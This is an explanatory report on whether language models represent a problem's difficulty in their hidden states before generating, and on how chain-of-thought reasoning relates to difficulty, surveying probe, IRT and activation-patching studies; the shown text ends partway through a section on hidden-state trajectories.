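# Do Language Models Know How Hard a Problem Is Before They Answer, and Do They Use Chain of Thought More When It Is Hard?

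## How a model reads a problem before it writes, and what "difficulty" can mean

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. A user sends it a prompt, such as a maths problem, and the model replies in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes the entire prompt before it produces the first token of the reply. Many models write intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer.

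This arrangement raises two questions. The first is whether the model's internal state already represents how hard the problem is once it has processed the prompt but written nothing, or whether difficulty shows only as the model works. Researchers can predict difficulty from that early state with simple statistical tools, but they disagree about what the prediction means. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) treats the early signal as a reflection of the prompt that fades during generation. The second question is whether the final answer depends more on the chain of thought for hard problems than for easy ones. In the terms of the title *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a chain of thought is load-bearing if its content constrains the final answer and decorative if it does not.

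The timing question may have more than one answer, because a model could have difficulty information at the end of the prompt and difficulty could also shape its internal states during generation. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) treats these as different quantities and measures them separately.

### From the prompt to the first token

Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, a collection of problems with numerical difficulty scores, include an easy item from an American school mathematics contest. One person frosts a cupcake every 20 seconds and another every 30 seconds, and the question is how many they frost together in 5 minutes. (The answer is 25.)

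Software first splits the text into tokens, perhaps forty of them, and the model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that came in. In simplified form, following the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the update at layer ℓ is

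h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output.

The vector h for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Gemma-2-9B-IT, the open Google model used in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, has 42 layers and hidden states of 3,584 numbers. A forty-token problem produces 1,680 hidden states in that model, or about six million numbers.

An attention head compares a "query" vector from the current token with a "key" vector from each available token, and scales the results into weights that sum to 1. It then uses these weights to average the tokens' "value" vectors, and adds a transformed version of that average to the current token's hidden state. If a head at the end of the cupcake problem gives weight 0.5 to the token "20", 0.3 to "30" and 0.2 to "minutes", the weighted average is half the value vector of "20" plus smaller shares of the other two.

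In models of this kind, a token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. The hidden state at "20" cannot contain anything about the 5 minutes, because that phrase comes later. Only positions at the very end of the prompt can combine information from the whole question. The last position has to combine it, because the model scores candidates for the next token from the vector there (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). Researchers therefore look there for a summary of the problem, but that summary may not include difficulty, since a model might choose a sensible opening word without it.

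Engineers call this pass over the prompt "prefill." All the prompt tokens are available from the start, so the model can process them in parallel, and it stores their keys and values in a cache. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) places the end of prefill at the first output token. After that, the model generates one token at a time. Each new token passes through all the layers, where attention heads draw on the cached prompt and everything the model has written so far.

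For the cupcake problem, the model might write that one person frosts 3 cupcakes a minute and the other 2. The chain of thought can then carry part of the calculation, because later tokens can attend to the written "3" and "2" and the model no longer has to derive both rates from the prompt. Some calculation may also happen before the model writes anything. Prefill runs the prompt through every layer, so a hidden state at the end of prefill could hold a partial solution as well as an impression of the question.

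Prefill ends and generation begins slightly after the end of the question. Chat software wraps each message in a template, a fixed set of markers that separate the user's words from the model's. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) lists the closing tokens for several model families. Qwen2.5's template ends the user's message, starts a new one and labels it as the assistant's. The template for DeepSeek-R1 also adds the marker that opens the model's reasoning. The software supplies these tokens, so they belong to prefill even though they look like the start of a reply. *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) explains that, in general, the request specifies the prompt tokens, so the model need not sample them but must still compute their keys and values.

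The closing tokens are also convenient for experiments because they are the same after every question, so any difference between their hidden states on two problems must come from the earlier text or its length. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses one vector of 2,560 numbers per layer, taken from the last prompt token, for each of 444 programming tasks. This report calls any information about difficulty or likely success in such vectors a pre-generation signal.

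### Human difficulty and model difficulty

Difficulty depends on who or what is solving the problem, and studies of language models use at least two kinds. Human difficulty is how hard people find a problem, measured by their success rates or by expert labels. Model difficulty is how often a particular model fails the problem under particular settings.

The raw share of students who solve a problem is an imperfect measure of human difficulty, because contests attract different students. A problem that 40% solve in a contest for strong entrants may be harder than one that 40% solve in an open contest. Item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing, estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Ding and colleagues use a version with an allowance for guessing:

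P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

Here θ is the person's ability, β is the problem's difficulty and c is the chance of guessing correctly. If a question has five options, c is 0.2, and a student whose ability equals the difficulty has a 60% chance of success. The chance is about 90% for a student two units above the difficulty and about 30% for a student two units below it.

Ding and colleagues rescale the estimated difficulties to a 0-to-1 scale. The cupcake problem scores 0.134, and about a tenth of the contest problems score lower. A problem about how many different integers a 16-by-16 table can contain, if no row or column has more than four different ones, scores 0.784, near the 89th percentile.

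An IRT score measures how hard a problem is for the test-takers, who are not always human. Easy2Hard-Bench uses the same formula to score contest maths from students' performance and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from the answers of thousands of language models on a public leaderboard. A score based on many models doesn't measure how hard a problem is for any one of them.

For a single model, Lugoloobi and colleagues use the expected success rate. A language model usually draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so repeated attempts at one problem can end in different answers. The researchers sample K answers, count each correct one as 1 and each wrong one as 0, and take the mean:

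estimated success rate = (number of correct answers) / K.

Suppose that 80% of students fail a contest problem, but a model answers it correctly in 9 of 10 samples, for an estimated failure rate of 10%. The problem has high human difficulty and low model difficulty. A tool that predicts human difficulty should rank it among the hard problems, while one that predicts this model's failures should rank it among the easy ones. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the results of over 20 models with field-test data from students and found that items difficult for people were frequently trivial for models.

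The estimate is noisy when K is small. If the true success rate is 0.9, the standard error is about 0.095 with 10 samples and about 0.13 with 5. Lugoloobi and colleagues used 50 samples per problem for the smaller models but only 5 for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that takes more compute to run. No tool can predict this sampling noise from the problem, so even the best possible tool would not agree perfectly with these labels.

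Model difficulty also depends on what counts as success. A study may check whether the model is right when it always picks the most likely token, whether the most common answer among several samples is right, or whether at least one sample is right. If four of ten samples give the correct answer and the six wrong answers all differ, the mean success rate is 0.4, but the most common answer is correct.

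### Linear probes and steering

The usual tool for finding difficulty in a hidden state is a linear probe, a small model that researchers train separately while the language model stays fixed. It computes

y = w·h + b,

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, b is a learned constant and y is the prediction. The dot means that the probe multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the products. With h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.3, 0.1, 0.4) and b = 0.05, the prediction is 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.75. A real probe does the same with thousands of numbers. (Lugoloobi and colleagues leave out b.)

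To train one, researchers run many problems through prefill, save each problem's hidden state at a chosen layer and position, and pair it with a difficulty label. They then fit the weights to bring the predictions as close as possible to the labels. For a yes-or-no label, such as whether the model will succeed, another function converts y into a probability.

The test must use problems that were not in the probe's training data. Hidden states often have several thousand dimensions, so a probe can have more weights than training examples, and it can then usually match its training labels exactly even if they are random. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on samples of 500 problems. They therefore split the problems into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, repeating this until each part had served as the test set. Researchers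 also commonly penalise large weights during fitting, which limits how closely the probe can fit chance patterns in the sample.

A probe that predicts well on new problems may be relying on simple features of the prompt, such as its length. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, prompt length alone predicted better than chance whether the first attempt would be right. The study therefore ran a second version of the probe after removing the part of each hidden-state dimension that length could linearly predict. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared their probes with predictors that used only the question's length or its words. If a probe does no better than these baselines, its result gives no reason to examine the model's internal states.

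Two numbers describe most probe results. One is Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (same order), with 0 meaning no relationship. If four problems have the true order 1, 2, 3, 4 and a probe swaps the middle two, the correlation is 0.8. Only order counts, so a probe can score 1 even if every difficulty it predicts is too low.

For yes-or-no outcomes, AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two successes score 0.9 and 0.6 and two failures score 0.7 and 0.2. The success scores higher in three of the four success-failure pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Accuracy can be misleading. If a model solves 92% of its problems, a rule that always predicts success is right 92% of the time but has an AUROC of 0.5.

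Steering means changing a model's hidden states while it runs, usually by adding a multiple of a vector such as a probe's weights, to see whether the model's behaviour changes. A consistent change is evidence that the vector's direction influences behaviour, though adding the vector may also disturb other processes in the model.

### Decodable, used and reported

Saying that a model "perceives difficulty" can mean that information about difficulty can be decoded from its hidden states, that the model uses this information, or that the model can report it.

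Successful probing on new problems, above the baselines, is evidence that difficulty is decodable, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates the difference with a tiny network that takes three numbers and computes three internal values: the sum of the first two, the sum of all three, and the third number alone. Its output copies the sum of all three. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the internal values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can read the sum of the first two numbers perfectly, yet changing that 5 to 50 leaves the output at 9.

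To show that a model uses difficulty information, researchers have to intervene. They can steer along the probe's direction, or remove the part of the hidden state that lies along it, and then check whether answers, accuracy or the length of the chain of thought change. A null result is weaker evidence than a positive one because, as Barez and colleagues point out, behaviour may survive the removal if the model holds the same information elsewhere. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows that language models, too, have a gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses. The study split hidden states into component features and found that switching off those that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the model's output far more often than switching off equally large sets that mattered only to the probe. That experiment concerned other behaviours, so researchers still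 have to test separately whether models use difficulty information.

We can test whether a model can report difficulty by asking it. Li and colleagues asked their models to rate exam items as an educator would. The ratings had an average Spearman correlation of only 0.28 with students' actual difficulty, ranging from 0.13 on medical licensing questions to 0.41 on SAT maths. The ratings also predicted the models' own errors poorly, with AUROCs close to the chance level of 0.5. This second result is less conclusive than it looks, because the models saw the correct solution when they gave their ratings and the prompt did not ask whether they would fail. Lugoloobi and colleagues cite earlier work by Saurav Kadavath and others in which models predicted their own correctness when asked for the probability that an answer was true. A poor report may therefore reflect the wording of the question,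 and it does not show that the hidden states lack information about difficulty.

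## The case that difficulty is represented before generation

By the end of prefill, a model has received all the information it will get about the problem. A linear probe on one hidden state from that point can rank new contest maths problems by difficulty in nearly the same order as human results do. A similar probe can separate most of the coding tasks a model will solve from those it will fail. Researchers have found such signals in dozens of models and in 21 languages. In one coding experiment, most of the signal remained after they removed the effect of prompt length. On this view, a model holds information about how hard a problem is before it starts solving it.

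In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) early Anthropic models to predict their chance of success on a question without reference to any particular answer. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) describes the predictions as satisfactory, except that the models struggled with novel tasks. The 2022 study is now mainly of historical interest because the models were proprietary and Kadavath and colleagues released no code for repeating their probing experiments. Fine-tuning also changes a model, so the new version may predict its success by means that the original lacked. Later studies avoid this problem by training only a probe.

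### Ranking maths and coding problems

Lugoloobi and Russell provide the broadest evidence. They tested 60 models, with half a billion to 72 billion parameters (the learned numbers inside a model), on three parts of Easy2Hard-Bench. Contest maths from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) and programming problems from the contest site Codeforces have difficulty labels based on human results, while the labels for the third part, GSM8K, come from language models.

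A separate probe was trained for each model, set of 500 problems, layer and closing token of the chat template, then scored by five-fold cross-validation. The best Spearman correlations were 0.88 on AMC, 0.81 on Codeforces and 0.58 on GSM8K, all from layers near the middle of 70-billion-parameter Llama-family models. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a probe with a correlation of 0.88 ranks two random problems correctly by difficulty about 85% of the time, and one with a correlation of 0.58 does so about 70% of the time.

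Small models did nearly as well on AMC. The lowest score, 0.82, came from a model with half a billion parameters. This makes the finding look general, but a model that small is unlikely to solve many contest problems, so its probe may rely on features that make a problem look hard rather than on any progress towards a solution.

Lugoloobi and Russell also fitted a trend with model size:

1 − correlation = C × N^−α,

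where N is the number of parameters and C and α are constants that they estimate from the data. On AMC, α is 0.045, so a model with ten times as many parameters should have a gap to perfect correlation that is about 10% smaller. That would raise a correlation of 0.84 to about 0.86. The trend is steeper on Codeforces (α = 0.066) and nearly flat on GSM8K (0.020).

The fit is modest. Size accounts for 40% of the variation between models in the logarithm of the gap on AMC (R² = 0.40), and only 12% on GSM8K (R² = 0.12). Individual models can break the pattern. For example, Qwen3-4B scored 0.871 on AMC, while Qwen3-32B, from the same family but with eight times as many parameters, scored 0.852.

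Lugoloobi and Russell also picked the layer and token position with the highest cross-validation score, and then reported that same score. A model with 80 layers and five closing tokens gives 400 probes, and the highest of 400 noisy scores tends to be a little too high. This bias is too small to explain the main result, since with 500 problems the random error in a correlation near 0.88 is only about 0.01. It matters more for the size trend on AMC, where all the models' scores are within 0.07 of each other and the larger models usually have more layers to choose from.

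A probe trained on English problems might also depend on English wording, such as phrases that contest writers tend to use in their hardest questions. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* by translating the AMC problems into 20 other languages with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They trained each probe on about 3,000 problems in one language and tested it on about 1,000 different problems, in the same language or another. Across four models, the average correlation was 0.80 to 0.85 within a language and only slightly lower, 0.76 to 0.78, between languages.

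In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, same-language probes worked best around layer 30 and cross-language probes around layer 16. Civelli and colleagues infer that a model first forms a representation of difficulty common to all languages and then refines it for the language of the prompt. Cross-language correlations fell by 0.18 at the late layer, to about 0.6. But the evidence for refinement is thin, because same-language correlations were only 0.014 lower at the middle layer than at the late one. The figures are slightly optimistic, since the researchers chose the layers and the penalty on large weights using results on the test problems.

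Translation removes the English wording but keeps the topic, the numbers and most of the mathematical notation, and long problems tend to stay long. The multilingual result therefore rules out some simple explanations but leaves others possible.

### What remains after controls

Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, tested several of the remaining explanations. They trained linear probes on DeepMath, a collection of maths problems labelled by difficulty. They describe the labels as human annotations and use them on a scale from 3 to 9. The probe's input is the last layer's hidden state at the final prompt token. The three models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1.

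On DeepMath, the probes' correlations with the labels ranged from 0.82 to 0.87. Lee and colleagues then used partial correlations to control for prompt length, topic and the entropy of the first output token, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens. A partial correlation removes the part of each ranking that the controls can predict, then correlates what is left.

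They also applied the DeepMath probes, without further training, to MATH500, a set of 500 problems in seven subjects with difficulty levels from 1 to 5.

| Model | DeepMath | DeepMath after controls | MATH500 | MATH500, average within subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

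The squared correlations fall sharply after controlling for length, topic and first-token entropy. For Qwen, the probe's ranking shares about 72% of its variance with the labels before the controls, but only 1% of the variance that remains after them. The figures are 75% and 18% for the DeepSeek model, and 67% and 8% for Llama. Much of what the probes predict on DeepMath therefore overlaps with these three variables.

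Topic, for example, could produce such an overlap. Suppose most of a dataset's topology problems are harder than its algebra problems. A probe that detected only topology would rank the whole dataset by difficulty fairly well, but it could not separate hard topology problems from easy ones.

Lee and colleagues applied the three controls together, so the partial correlations don't show how much each one matters. For Llama, however, entropy correlates with the labels at only 0.18, too weakly to explain the fall from 0.82 to 0.29. Length or topic must account for most of that fall. For Qwen, entropy correlates with the labels at 0.60, and still at 0.37 after controlling for the probe, so entropy contains some difficulty information that the probe misses.

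The fall under these controls weakens the claim that the probes measure difficulty itself rather than features that usually accompany it. It does not make the early signal spurious, though. First-token entropy is itself a pre-generation signal, so controlling for it removes some of the information at issue, and topic can be a cause of difficulty.

The MATH500 results give some support for the early signal. The correlations fall by about half or more, but the average prediction still rises with each difficulty level in all three models. For Qwen, it rises from 2.3 at level 1 to 4.6 at level 5. The correlations within subjects are close to the overall ones, so differences between subjects cannot explain the ranking.

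The DeepSeek model scores highest on DeepMath, both before and after controls, and lowest on MATH500. Lee and colleagues suggest that its training on reasoning compressed the difficulty-related variation in its hidden states, but this is only a guess because the study has just one such model.

### Predicting the model's own success

Researchers can also test whether an early hidden state predicts if the model will answer correctly. For a given prompt, the model and its sampling settings fix the probability of every possible reply, and therefore the chance of a correct one. With unlimited computing power, one could calculate that chance before the first token. A small probe tests whether the hidden state contains this information in a form the probe can read.

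*The LLM Already Knows* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats generation as a Markov chain, a process in which the chances of the next state depend only on the current one. The model moves to a new state each time it samples a token. The state after t tokens of the reply, s(t), contains the hidden states so far and the latest token. The initial state, s(0), contains only the question and what prefill has produced from it.

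They next define a reward, which is 0 until the reply ends and then equals the quality of the reply, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The value V of a state is the reward that the model can expect to reach from it. At the end of the reply, V equals the reward. Before that,

V(s(t)) = γ × average of V(s(t+1)),

where the average runs over the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The constant γ is a discount factor, and values below 1 reduce the value of rewards that lie many tokens ahead. If γ is 1, V is simply the chance of a correct answer.

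Suppose a model starts a problem with a good method half the time and a poor method the other half. It succeeds in 90% of the attempts that start with the good method and 30% of those that start with the poor one. The values after these openings are 0.9 and 0.3, so the value at the end of prefill is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

No one can compute this average over all possible replies, so Zhu and colleagues train a small neural network, F, to estimate it. The language model first answers the training questions, and F assigns a value to the hidden state at each token of each reply. Training then compares neighbouring estimates through the error

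δ = γF(s(t+1)) − F(s(t)).

At the last token, the actual reward replaces F(s(t+1)). Training adjusts F to reduce the squared errors. With γ at 1, if F gives 0.6 for one state and 0.8 for the next, the error is 0.2, and training moves the two estimates closer together. The reward corrects the estimate at the end of the reply, and over many replies the correction spreads back to the initial state. Once trained, F can estimate a question's value from the initial state alone, and the question counts as hard if that value is at or below a chosen threshold.

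In practice, F is a two-layer network rather than a linear probe, and it receives only the last layer's hidden state at the current token, which is much less than the full state in the definition. On MMBench, a set of questions about images, giving F two or three consecutive states instead of one changed the AUROC by less than 0.01.

Zhu and colleagues labelled a question easy only if the language model answered it correctly in all three runs. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that accepts images as well as text, F reached an AUROC of 0.94 on MMBench and 0.93 on the science questions of ScienceQA. It reached 0.81 on CommonsenseQA and 0.73 on StrategyQA, two sets of text questions, but only 0.67 on the multi-step maths problems of GSM8K. When they asked the same model to assess each question's difficulty, the AUROCs were between 0.45 and 0.52, close to chance.

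Zhu and colleagues compared F with five other methods, but none was a simple classifier trained on the question's words. Some of F's success may therefore come from recognising types of question that the model tends to get wrong. Results on new datasets were mixed. F scored 0.89 on MMBench after training on ScienceQA, but only 0.66 on CommonsenseQA after training on StrategyQA.

F did no better than chance when the researchers trained it on a Qwen model and applied it to a Llama model. This result is weak evidence that Llama lacks a signal of its own, because separately trained models do not share a coordinate system for their hidden states. In practice, software can use F to save computation by requesting one answer to an easy question and several to a hard one. This works even if the model itself does not use the signal.

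*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* has a simpler design and stricter testing. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a four-billion-parameter model, solved 178 of 444 LiveCodeBench programming tasks on its first attempt. The study randomly split the tasks 50 times, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. For each split, it used cross-validation on the training set to choose which layer to probe and how strongly to penalize large weights. It then tested the resulting probe once on the test set, so the choice of layer could not inflate the probe's score.

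The probe's average AUROC was 0.881. Removing the linear effect of prompt length from the hidden states lowered it to 0.842. A model that used only length reached 0.657, and more flexible length-only models did no better. Length therefore explains little of the probe's success.

The choice of layer also mattered little. The study examined eight layers, all in the upper part of the network, and their cross-validation scores differed by only 0.005. If other models behave similarly, choosing the best layer added little to Lugoloobi and Russell's correlations.

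However, this experiment controls only for prompt length. LiveCodeBench sorts its tasks into easy, medium and hard, and a probe could do well by detecting these tiers, without any information specific to this model. The study also limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, so some attempts may have failed because the code was too long. In that case, the probe would partly be predicting the solution's length. Tests on other models, with controls for the tier and type of task, would show how far the result extends.

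### Factual questions, word problems and plans

An early signal for one kind of question need not work for another. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested this in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They collected hidden states at the final prompt token and computed two averages, one for the questions a model answered correctly and one for the questions it got wrong. The difference between the averages gives a direction:

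w = average for correct answers − average for wrong answers.

The score for a new question is how far its hidden state lies along the direction w. The researchers chose the layer using 10,000 trivia questions set aside for that purpose. They then found w from other trivia questions and applied it to different subjects.

On new trivia questions, the AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.83 across the models. The same direction scored 0.73 to 0.88 on which country a city belongs to, 0.68 to 0.83 on the birth years of notable people, and 0.59 to 0.77 on Olympic gold medals. About 160 trivia questions were enough to find a useful direction, and 2,560 matched the result from the full set of more than 48,000.

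Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained a classifier on embeddings of the questions, which are numerical summaries of the text produced by a separate OpenAI model. This classifier beat the hidden-state direction on new trivia questions for five of the six models, so the text alone is enough to predict much of a model's success within a familiar dataset. But the hidden-state direction transferred better to questions about cities, birth years and simple arithmetic for all six models. This is good evidence that the hidden states contain something useful beyond what the classifier learned from the text.

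The direction may track familiarity. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had some of the highest scores. Questions to which models replied "I don't know" usually scored at the low end. Familiarity is a good guide to success when the answer is a single fact that the model has either learned or not, but a poorer one when the answer takes several steps.

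The trivia direction was close to useless on GSM8K's multi-step word problems, with AUROCs from 0.50 to 0.60, but it scored 0.78 to 0.86 on single calculations such as 531 times 955. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the signal does not extend to mathematical reasoning, which is too broad given the scores on single calculations.

The GSM8K result also may not hold when a model can write out its steps before answering. The example answers in the prompt gave a final number straight after each question, which led the models to answer without a chain of thought, and they solved only 11% to 44% of the problems.

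Despite this failure, the hidden states do contain some information about GSM8K. A classifier that the researchers built from GSM8K's own training problems had an accuracy of 0.65 to 0.67, against about 0.50 for one built from trivia. Most of the directions from their smaller datasets were nearly at right angles to each other. The models may therefore have several signals that predict success on different kinds of question, rather than one general scale of difficulty.

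Planning tasks point the same way. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, studied 1,040 items that ask, for example, whether an action is possible in a given situation or whether a goal can be reached. They fitted several IRT models to the results of language models on these items. The best balance between fit and simplicity came from a version with two abilities, both of which a model needs in order to succeed:

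P(correct) = P(first ability suffices) × P(second ability suffices).

If the two chances are 0.9 and 0.2, the chance of a correct answer is 0.18, so a strong ability cannot make up for a weak one. Larger models and chains of thought improved the ability to judge single actions and their immediate effects, but did little for the ability to judge which situations a plan can reach. A probe that gives each item a single difficulty score would not show this difference.

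Huang and colleagues also trained a linear probe to classify candidate answers to planning items as valid or invalid from hidden states. Its average accuracy was 0.66, compared with 0.50 for the models' stated judgements of the same answers. As in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the hidden states contained information that the models' output did not reflect. But the probe classified existing answers, so its accuracy does not measure how well a model represents a problem's difficulty before attempting it.

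## The case that difficulty emerges during generation

On the opposing view, prefill can compute only a limited amount about a problem's difficulty. A problem may look hard from the prompt, but the actual obstacles, such as an overlooked case or an approach that fails, appear only as the model writes. The hidden state at the end of prefill would therefore hold at most a guess based on how similar problems usually turn out, and most of the information about how hard this problem is for this model would arrive during generation.

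### What a fixed number of layers can do

During prefill, each layer can use only the results of the layers below it. A longer prompt therefore adds more parallel computation but no more sequential steps. Gemma-2-9B-IT has 42 layers, so its prefill allows at most 42 sequential updates.

Writing removes this limit. Each token the model chooses enters at the bottom layer, and the next pass can build on it. The hundredth token of a reply can therefore depend on a sequence of 100 × 42 = 4,200 updates. Later tokens can use a layer's cached keys and values only at that same layer, so if the model works out a result near the top of the network, it has to write the result down before the lower layers can use it.

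William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal formalized this argument in "The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought." Under standard assumptions about computational complexity, intermediate tokens let a transformer (the type of network described here) solve problems it could not solve by answering immediately, and the gain depends on how many tokens it may write. These results describe what happens as problems grow without limit while the model stays the same size, so they don't predict where a real model will fail.

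The number of steps in a written solution is also a poor guide to the number a network needs. Adding 1,000 numbers one at a time takes 999 steps, but adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, takes only 10 rounds. Language models can do some multi-step work without writing out the steps. In *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (2024), Yijiong Yu made Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answer arithmetic problems directly, and it got more than half of the five-step problems right. Models with about 7 billion parameters could hardly answer multi-step problems this way without special training.

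The argument is most convincing when nothing in the prompt reveals how hard the problem is. For example, the smallest positive whole numbers that satisfy x² − 60y² = 1 are x = 31 and y = 4, so trying values of y in turn finds the solution on the fourth try. If the 60 becomes 61, the same search runs until y = 226,153,980. The two prompts differ by one digit, and a reader who has never seen such equations has no reason to rate either as harder.

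Most problems contain more clues to their difficulty. Anyone can tell, without doing either calculation, that multiplying two 20-digit numbers will take longer than multiplying two 2-digit numbers. Topic, length and the number of conditions are also useful clues. The theorem limits which answers a model can compute in prefill, but it doesn't rule out a difficulty estimate based on such clues. Lugoloobi and Russell's success with models probably too small to solve many of the problems suggests that such estimates exist. The argument does imply that an early estimate will be incomplete when the difficulty lies in steps that prefill cannot reach.

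### Which results exist before the chain begins

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, studied how much of a solution a model works out before it writes. They used arithmetic problems in which every value was a single digit, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". The prompt included three worked examples, and the model then wrote a chain of thought that restated the equations, gave B = 5, and substituted it to reach A = 6.

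The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each variable at every token position and layer, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. The table gives the probes' best accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B across five types of problem, grouped by how many calculations each value requires. It leaves out one variable that is not needed for the answer.

| Calculations needed | Best accuracy before the chain | Best accuracy during the chain |
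|---|---|---|
| 0 (the prompt states the value) | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 36–51% | 100% |
| 2 | 17–23% | 95–100% |
| 3 | 18% | 100% |

A probe with 18% accuracy has probably found nothing. Kudo and colleagues tested nine models on the problem type shown above, and for five of them the early accuracy for A was exactly 17.8%, as expected if the probes simply guessed the most common digit. The early accuracy for B, which takes one calculation, ranged from 29% to 67% (in Qwen2.5-32B), so some models may do part of the first step in advance. Otherwise, the values became readable only a few tokens before the model wrote them.

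The unneeded variable also required one calculation. Accuracy for this variable was 44% before the chain of thought and 24% during it, so the model apparently left the unneeded calculation unfinished.

Kudo and colleagues then used activation patching to test which hidden states the model's answer depends on. They ran Qwen2.5-7B on one problem, such as A = 1 + B with B = 2 + 4, and stored its hidden states. Next, they ran it on a different problem, such as A = 2 + B with B = 1 + 3, and replaced the hidden states for one equation in four neighbouring layers with the stored ones. If the answer changes from 6 to 7, the answer to the first problem, those hidden states influence the result.

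Replacing hidden states in the chain of thought often changed the answer, while replacing those in the problem statement had little effect. Each value depended mainly on the latest equation containing the necessary information. Even the first calculated value, B, hardly depended on the original equation in the prompt, because the model had already restated that equation in the chain, though in models outside the Qwen family B did depend weakly on the prompt.

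The researchers kept the text of the chain fixed during these tests, so each intermediate result was already available to the model. The patching results are good evidence that the final answer draws on the chain, but the study doesn't address whether the hidden states from prefill influence what the model writes in the chain.

An earlier version of the same study, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024), suggests the opposite. In a 2025 revision, probes on Qwen2.5-7B decoded values that needed one calculation with 99% to 100% accuracy before the chain began. In the main experiments of the version published at a 2026 conference, the reported accuracy for such values in this model was at most 51%. It reached about 70% in extra tests where the model wrote only the results or only the final answer.

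One possible reason is that the published version does not allow the same arithmetic expression in both the training and the test problems. Only 110 sums and differences of two digits have a single-digit result, so 10,000 training problems could easily include them all. Without this rule, a probe could learn that the pattern for "2 + 3" goes with 5, even if the model had not added the numbers. This explanation is an inference from the design, but the rule makes the published figures more trustworthy even if the explanation is wrong.

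The published results describe what models do before writing a chain of thought, which may be less than they can do. Qwen2.5-7B answered 77.8% of two-step problems correctly without writing the intermediate result, and 99.5% when it wrote that result first. Its layers must therefore have handled both steps for most of the problems. Yet the best probe read the answer only 41% of the time before the reply started, and 81% afterwards. The model seems to calculate an answer when it is about to use it.

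These experiments support the claim that models do much of the work only once they start writing. They are weaker evidence about difficulty, because the probes tested for the values of variables. A reader can count a problem's equations and see that a three-step problem is harder than a one-step problem without solving either. A hidden state could likewise encode the number of steps without their results.

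The conclusion also applies only to tasks that require reasoning. Kudo and colleagues cite an experiment by Kyle Cox in which a probe at the end of the prompt could predict the model's answers to sports questions, which need only factual knowledge. Its predictions were poor on a logical deduction task.

### How difficulty relates to the path of the hidden states

If difficulty affects how a model works during generation, its hidden states should change differently on hard problems, not just for longer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Anders Gjølbye, Lars Kai Hansen and Sanmi Koyejo looked for such differences in 500 Codeforces programming problems, 500 maths problems and 500 Boolean satisfiability puzzles, which ask whether any assignment of "true" and "false" meets a list of conditions. They made six comparisons between a model trained to reason at length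 and an ordinary instruction-tuned model from the same family.

The researchers used item response theory (IRT) to estimate each problem's difficulty from the results of 32 language models. These estimates measure difficulty for language models in general, and they had correlations of only 0.55 with Codeforces ratings and 0.42 with the maths problems' difficulty levels.

The researchers recorded the hidden state every ten generated tokens, at five layers. The successive states at one layer form a path, and they measured how direct that path is:

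directness = distance from the first state to the last / total length of the path.

A person who walks 3 km east and then 4 km north covers 7 km but ends up 5 km from the start, so the directness is 5/7, or about 0.71.

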